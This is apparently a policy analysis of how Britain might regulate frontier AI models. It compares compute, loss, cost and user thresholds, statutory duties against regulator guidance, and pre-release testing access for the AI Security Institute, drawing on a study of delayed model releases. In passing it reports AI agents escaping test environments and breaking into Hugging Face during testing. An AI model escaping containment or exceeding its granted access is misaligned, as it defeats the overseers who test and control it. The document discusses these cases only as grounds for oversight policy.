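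Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, and a lower score is better. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies agree on limits based on loss and other measures, and not cross each limit until they can monitor their models well enough. Loss would reflect improvements in algorithms, which compute does not. But Kaplan notes that it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns to write code and solve scientific problems, among other things. A regulator could also compare companies only if they measured loss on the same text. Loss is probably more useful for companies pacing their own work than as a legal threshold.

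New York dropped its $100 million cost threshold, which would have been a weak one. The San Francisco company's model would take about 28 million hours to train on Nvidia H100 chips running at half their peak speed. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, training would cost $56 million, well below the threshold. A fixed cost threshold would also become more lenient as chip prices fell. If they halved, the company could train a model twice as large for the same money.

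**Revenue and users.** A regulator can check revenue in a company's accounts, and a revenue threshold protects small firms from expensive duties. A user threshold suits risks that grow with a model's audience, such as manipulation. In December 2025 China's internet regulator published draft rules for AI companions that would have required a security assessment at one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. Neither threshold helps with a model that escapes during testing, before it has any revenue or users.

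A regulator can designate individual models using any evidence it has, including a model's test results, popularity and record of incidents. Designation is the only one of these options that could cover models like DeepSeek's without changing the rules for everybody else. It takes time and expert staff, though, and a company can challenge the decision in court. A developer also can't know in advance whether a regulator will designate its model.

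On paper, the EU has the best rules because they combine compute, capability and designation. A more efficient successor to the San Francisco company's model, trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, could therefore still be placed in the upper tier. In practice, the AI Office would first have to notice how capable the model was, and it has few staff to do this. The definitions in California and New York don't allow regulators to add models below the compute threshold, so a model trained with just under 10²⁶ FLOP is not a frontier model there, however dangerous tests show it to be.

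## Statutory duties or regulator guidance

Parliament could regulate frontier models in three broad ways. It could write detailed duties into a statute. It could leave regulators to publish guidance on the laws they already enforce, which is roughly the UK's position today. Or it could pass a short statute with broad duties and leave the details to a code or secondary legislation, as the EU has largely done.

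The third design suits the most capable models best, mainly because guidance cannot give anyone the power to test a model or stop its release. British ministers object that a law could make the country lose access to the best models. The evidence supports a narrower concern, that unclear rules and slow regulators delay some releases, though rarely those of the most capable models.

### Rules, standards and co-regulation

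Lawyers distinguish rules, such as a 30 mph speed limit, from standards, such as a ban on careless driving. Drivers know in advance exactly what the speed limit forbids, but a court decides afterwards whether someone drove carelessly. The AI Act contains both rules, such as its presumption about models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and standards, such as its duty to provide "adequate" cybersecurity.

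In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow compared the costs of rules and standards. Rules cost more to write because legislators have to work out beforehand what the law requires, while standards cost more to apply because every company and court has to work it out again. A rule is therefore worth writing when the same situation comes up often.

On this reasoning, incident reporting suits a rule, because a two-day deadline works equally well for every company. A standard is better for deciding whether a new model's biological risk is acceptable. Only a few developers release leading models, and each model differs from the last, so a detailed rule could be out of date by the second time it was applied.

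But courts usually apply standards after something has gone wrong. Drivers can learn what counts as careless from a judgment about someone else's crash, whereas an engineered epidemic would do too much harm to be an acceptable way to learn. A standard for frontier models therefore needs a body with the expertise and access to apply it before release.

In the literature on co-regulation, *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, argues that regulators should begin with persuasion and move up a pyramid of sanctions, from warnings and fines to the loss of a licence. Companies cooperate at the persuasion stage partly because they know that harsher sanctions can follow. The book also proposes "enforced self-regulation", in which a company writes its own rules and a regulator approves them and punishes breaches.

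The EU code comes close to that model, although the AI Office does not approve companies' safety frameworks. The UK has only the bottom of the pyramid for frontier models, because AISI can try to persuade a developer but no regulator can take over if that fails.

### The three designs compared

| | Detailed duties in statute | Guidance under existing law | Broad statutory duties with a code or secondary legislation |
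|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of revision | Slow, because changes need a new Act | Fast, often within months | Slow for the duties, faster for the details |
| Certainty for developers | High until the text becomes outdated | Low, because courts may disagree with the regulator | Fairly high for those who follow the code |
| Expertise | Whatever legislators can gather before the vote | Regulators' knowledge of their own sectors | Regulators, technical bodies and industry |
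| Democratic control | Strong, because Parliament votes on the details | Weak, because regulators write the guidance | Strong over the aims, weaker over the details |
| Power to compel access or stop a release | Yes, if the statute grants it | Only where existing law already grants it | Yes, if the statute grants it |

Recent examples suggest that regulators can change guidance faster than legislatures can pass laws. The EU's Digital Omnibus took just over eight months from proposal to entry into force, which is quick for EU legislation. The UK's cyber bill had still not passed almost thirteen months after its introduction. By contrast, the Commission raised its threshold for general-purpose models from 10²² to 10²³ FLOP simply by revising its draft guidelines.

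But a text that is easy to revise may not get updated. The EU code has apparently not changed since July 2025, despite the escapes from test environments in 2026.

Britain has used the third design before. In the early 1970s, hundreds of separate regulations covered safety in particular trades and with particular machines, and a committee under Lord Robens complained that there was too much law. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 introduced broad duties and allowed a regulator to approve codes of practice. If prosecutors show that an employer did not follow a relevant part of an approved code, the court must find the breach proved unless the employer shows that it complied with the duty some other way. A developer that neither signs the EU code nor follows a standard must similarly show that it complies by other means.

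The comparison has a weakness. British inspectors had visited factories for more than a century before 1974, so the people who drafted the codes knew what made workplaces dangerous. Nobody has comparable experience with frontier models, and the first codes for them will contain more guesses.

### What happened when voluntary access stopped

The case for a statute became stronger in September 2026, when Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to AISI, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026). This was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release evaluations, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). Just over two weeks later, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that AISI would not get to test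 new models from OpenAI either.

The interruption seems to have been short. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) called it a White House hold. On 12 October, the AI minister said AISI would keep its access. But while the hold lasted, the UK had no legal means of getting the models.

Earlier, in 2024, a committee of MPs found that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release, despite the agreement at the Bletchley Park summit. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that the committee asked the next government to identify any developers that had refused.

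The best reply to the case for a statutory duty is that a British statute cannot overrule the US government. Suppose Parliament had required developers to give AISI each leading model 20 business days before its UK release, and the US government then told a developer not to share one. The developer could obey both governments only by keeping the model out of Britain, so AISI would still be unable to test it and British users would lose access to it. That might be the right result for a very dangerous model, although criminals abroad could still use it against British targets.

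Officials also worry that AISI could lose its early access to American tools if the UK creates a regulator, according to a Guardian report cited by Constantin. This would be a real loss, because the government needs to know what these tools can do before criminals find out. AISI found, for instance, that two OpenAI tools could beat its hardest hacking test in five hours.

The usual answer is to separate testing from enforcement. *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a joint paper by the Tony Blair Institute with industry, academics and civil society groups, recommended making AISI independent by statute but not turning it into a regulator, because that would threaten its position as a trusted technical body. Another organisation could then hold the power to demand access. This separation would only partly reassure developers, who would expect AISI's findings to reach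 the enforcer eventually.

### Hidden incidents and careful companies

Developers have good reasons to keep embarrassing incidents quiet, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded that voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee disclosure. Secrecy also harms other developers. If an agent escapes through a flaw in widely used testing software, every company using that software needs to know.

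A legal duty to report incidents does not guarantee that developers will report them. OpenAI filed no formal report with the EU about the RubyGems incident of May 2026, and it was unclear whether the EU AI Act required one. The duty has to define an incident clearly, and someone has to be able to check the company's records. A statute can provide for both. Under the UK's current arrangements, a developer that does not disclose a model's escape during testing usually breaks no AI-specific rule, even if a regulator has clearly asked for openness.

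Competition can also discourage thorough testing. If one developer spends three months testing a model's hacking abilities and its rival spends a week, the more careful company loses almost three months of sales, and customers cannot easily see what they gained from the delay. Anthropic made its pause commitment depend partly on what competitors do, which suggests that this pressure is real. A statute could require the same minimum testing from both companies.

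The statute would apply only to models sold in Britain, but a foreign rival that wanted British customers would have to follow it too.

### Whether developers keep their promises

The most direct study of voluntary commitments is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Wang, Huang and colleagues. They scored the public disclosures of 16 companies using a detailed scoring guide based on eight commitments that companies had made to the Biden administration from 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights from theft was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

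The study measures how far outsiders can verify the companies' promises, and the results are poor. A company with excellent security that published nothing about it would score zero, so a zero does not prove that a company left its weights unprotected. Even so, a commitment that a government cannot verify gives it little more assurance than no commitment.

The record on safety frameworks is also mixed. Many developers published one, but several leading companies later weakened or dropped their promises to pause at dangerous thresholds. They were free to change a promise when it became expensive to keep, which is when the public most needs it kept.

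Statutory duties do not guarantee better behaviour either, and without sanctions they can be as ineffective as voluntary promises. In January 2026, researchers found no training summaries from six leading developers. The AI Act already required these summaries for new models, but the Commission could not yet impose fines.

### The case for guidance

The best argument for guidance is that the technology changes faster than legislation. California's compute threshold, for example, already misses some of the leading models just over a year after its adoption.

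Judgements about risk become outdated just as quickly. In September 2024, the Tony Blair Institute and its partners judged that the frontier models of the time posed limited cyber and biological risks, and that a restrictive approach was unjustified at that point. Less than two years later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Detailed duties based on the 2024 assessment would probably have focused on the wrong things.

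However, guidance would not have stopped the break-in. A regulator could have published new advice on containing agents the next morning, but none had the power to inspect OpenAI's tests or make the company follow the advice. The speed of the technology is a good reason to keep technical details out of an Act, but not to delay giving a regulator the power to inspect.

Supporters of guidance also point out that early mistakes in a statute persist. California's definition of a reportable loss of control excludes cases in which nobody is hurt, and correcting it would require legislation. Companies build their compliance departments around the first version of a law, and may then resist improvements that would make their investment worthless.

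But deciding not to legislate can also be an early mistake. In February 2024 the UK government acknowledged a gap in responsibility for the most capable models, and that gap is still open. In a Lords debate in June 2026, one speaker rejected the claim that it was "too soon to legislate" and complained that waiting had produced only "partial, piecemeal and voluntary action" (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

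Regulators know their sectors. A medicines regulator understands how a wrong answer can harm a patient, and a financial regulator knows which errors could bring down a bank. Both can explain to hospitals or banks how existing duties apply to AI without a new law. For most uses of AI, this is a strong argument for leaving regulation to them.

Relying on existing sector regulators works less well for frontier models, because some of their risks arise before the model reaches any sector. Funding is also a problem. According to the Tony Blair Institute, by September 2024 the government had allocated £10 million to improve existing regulators' ability to deal with AI, compared with £400 million for AISI up to 2030. Some uses, such as education technology, had no regulator.

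Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found similar gaps in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), which lists uncertain legal liability and a fragmented regulatory landscape among the problems with existing protections. According to Rijo's *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (2026), the report's 20 recommendations would give developers due diligence duties instead of leaving all responsibility to the organisations that use their systems.

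### What the study of delayed releases found

Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, is more concerned with how developers would respond to a law than with how it would be written. He told the BBC that the difficulty would come if Britain took a legal step and "lost access to the frontier models". *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) also quotes him as saying that dealing with the risks is "not as easy" as passing a law.

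The best available evidence comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a paper by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. The paper covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. GovAI checked whether each model reached the EU and the UK at the same time as the United States, and used public sources to find the most likely reason when it did not.

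| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Releases delayed or withheld | 11% (about 41) | 7% (about 26) |
| Meta's releases delayed or withheld | About 26% | About 15% |
| Delays to the model ranked most capable at the time | One, of 71 days | None |

Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus was the only top-ranked model delayed in the EU, and the delay affected only its web app. EU developers could build products on the model from the same day as American developers.

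The researchers found 68 delays and non-releases, apparently counting the two markets separately. They tentatively attributed 56 mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. Data protection law was the main regulatory barrier, particularly where companies trained models on personal data. Models that handled images, sound or live video had more trouble than text-only models.

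The study gives every release the same weight, so a short wait for a minor model counts as much as the permanent absence of a major one. Its account of causes also relies heavily on what companies chose to disclose. CEPA, an American think tank, wrote that many European policymakers suspected technology companies of slowing their launches to make a political point. The companies said they were being prudent. If the policymakers were right, the figures overstate the effect of the rules themselves, although customers still go without any product a company withholds in protest.

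Delays became rarer over time. GovAI found no publicly released model that a company had delayed or withheld from either market in the first five months of 2026. US export controls had a greater effect, leading Anthropic to withdraw its widely available Fable model and the version of Mythos it offered to selected organisations. GovAI suggests that US national security policy may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation.

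### Why the UK has delays without an AI statute

Smith cites the UK's 7% as proof that regulatory friction already keeps frontier models from Britain. The figure is correct, but the UK has no law on frontier models that could have caused it. The most likely cause is data protection law, which the UK inherited from the EU and has kept in broadly similar form.

For the same reason, the gap of four percentage points does not measure the effect of the AI Act. GovAI found no strong evidence that the Act had delayed anything. *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the researchers qualified this finding, because the duties on models applied for only the last ten months of the study and the Commission could not enforce them until after the study ended. No comparable study appears to cover the months since August 2026.

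Companies do blame other laws for late products. Markeviciute (2026), in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, names the AI Act and the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest online platforms, as common explanations. These explanations often concern features inside phones or search engines, while GovAI studied releases of language models. Some products were late in both the EU and the UK. For example, OpenAI's video generator Sora was still unavailable in both in January 2025, weeks after its launch elsewhere (Fortune, 2025).

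If the two data protection laws are so similar, something else must explain why the EU had more delays. In *AI at Risk in the EU*, Arnal (2025) argues that the cause is how authorities apply the law, and uses Meta as her main example. In May 2024, Meta told users it would train its AI on their public Facebook and Instagram posts unless they objected. A campaign group complained to eleven national authorities, and in June Meta paused the plan in both the EU and the UK.

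In the UK, Meta discussed its AI training plan with one regulator, the ICO, and made it easier for users to object. On 13 September it announced that it would go ahead. The ICO did not formally approve the training but let it proceed. In the EU, the Irish regulator referred the question to a board of European authorities. The board published an opinion on 17 December but left national authorities to judge each case. Arnal counts up to 46 authorities that could interpret the law differently, including Germany's regional authorities.

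Guidance can hold up a release just as a statute can. UK and EU data protection law contain the same broad test of "legitimate interests", and the delay in Meta's case came from waiting for regulators to explain it. A faster regulator is not necessarily a better one, and people who did not want Meta to use their old posts may prefer the slower process.

A new UK law could reduce the risk by giving the job to a single regulator, as the AI Act does for models, and by publishing the code well before the duties begin. The EU left developers only about three weeks between the final code and the start of the duties.

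### Would a UK law cost access?

Market size should affect a developer's decision. The EU has about 450 million people and the UK about 69 million. Suppose a developer's profits are proportional to population, so that it earns £1 billion a year in the EU and about £150 million in the UK. If compliance costs £30 million a year in each market, it would take 3% of the developer's EU profits but 20% of its UK profits.

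The developer in this example would still make £120 million in the UK, so it has no reason to leave. If each model also needed a £5 million assessment, the developer would release its flagship but might hold back a smaller product, such as an image model that it expected to earn only £3 million there.

Market size cannot be the whole explanation, because the EU, the larger market, had more delays. Its size may even have encouraged its authorities to be stricter, since they could expect companies to stay. A smaller country cannot count on that, so Reynolds is right to consider how companies would react.

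How much access the UK would risk depends on the duty:

- **Sending existing documents:** a developer that sells an upper-tier model in the EU already needs a risk assessment. Sending a copy to a British regulator would cost very little.
- **Reporting incidents:** this is also cheap, and it need not delay a release.
- **Giving testers access:** this costs staff time and may conflict with American restrictions, as the events of September suggest.
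- **Waiting for permission:** this delays every covered release by design, and a regulator with too few staff would make the delay longer.

A law limited to the first two duties would be unlikely to drive developers away, especially if the UK accepted documents written for the EU. Britain would then depend partly on EU rules that it no longer helps to write. A law requiring permission before release would be a much greater risk. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) notes that British organisations increasingly get advanced AI through software subscriptions and cloud services, so one withheld model could affect many industries.

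Losing access could also weaken the country's security. Smith points to a flaw in PHP, a programming language most websites use, that somebody found with OpenAI's tools in October 2026. Without such tools, British defenders would find flaws more slowly, while attackers abroad kept using the tools. A minister could reasonably accept a short delay for a better test, but not a permanent loss of access.

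Metreweli, the head of MI6, compared independent testing before release with safety checks on aircraft and medicines. The comparison supports a statute better than a voluntary norm, because companies cannot legally sell medicines or fly passengers without official approval. She also contrasted AISI's annual budget of £80 million with worldwide spending on AI of more than £2 trillion. AISI would need more money if compulsory testing relied on it, or the queue for tests could itself restrict access.

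International agreement would reduce the risk, because a developer could not avoid the rules by leaving one country. The government hopes to use its G20 presidency in 2027 to agree common safeguards. In September 2026, Narayan (2026) told the business committee's chair that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Reynolds's comments in December narrowed that range, but the GovAI figures are little reason to rule out the less burdensome duties. John Lidiard, who co-wrote the study, asked policymakers only to consider delays as one factor when designing AI rules.

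### Keeping a statute up to date

Parliament can pass a law now and let others update the details. The Tony Blair Institute recommended keeping thresholds, requirements, model access, evaluation metrics and reporting formats largely out of the Act. It also warned against copying companies' voluntary commitments directly into law, because not all of them translate easily into binding duties.

The objection is that this can leave Parliament with very little to decide. If ministers set the threshold and write the requirements, they decide which companies have duties and what those duties are, while Parliament has approved only the powers to do so. Smith makes this complaint about the AI clause in the cyber bill. MPs' power to reject secondary legislation is a weak safeguard because they hardly ever use it. The House of Commons went more than forty years after 1979 without voting down a statutory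 instrument.

It would be sensible to separate political decisions from technical ones. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee says that a government accountable to Parliament must decide which risks society should accept. An Act could therefore set out the kinds of harm it covers, the companies that ministers may regulate, the powers to demand access and stop a release, and the maximum penalties. Ministers or a regulator could decide how to run a test or fill in a form.

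A compute threshold belongs in both groups. It looks technical, but raising it from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP could free several companies from their duties. In the EU, legislators can only block a change to the threshold. A UK law could go further and require both Houses to approve a new threshold, with advice from AISI published beforehand.

Codes are easier to update than statutes, but someone still has to decide to update them. The EU's two-year review period seems long for a technology that changes this quickly. A law could instead require the regulator to decide, within three months of any serious incident, whether the code needs changing and to publish its reasons. Developers would still need time to adjust, and frequent changes would reduce the certainty they value in a code.

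The strongest protection for Parliament is an expiry date. In July 2014, MPs and peers passed the Data Retention and Investigatory Powers Act in less than a week, but they made it expire at the end of 2016. Parliament had to return to the subject, and spent most of 2016 debating a replacement. An AI law could similarly lapse after three years unless Parliament renewed it. But a busy or divided Parliament might miss the date, and the regulator would then lose its power to inspect models at a time developers could predict.
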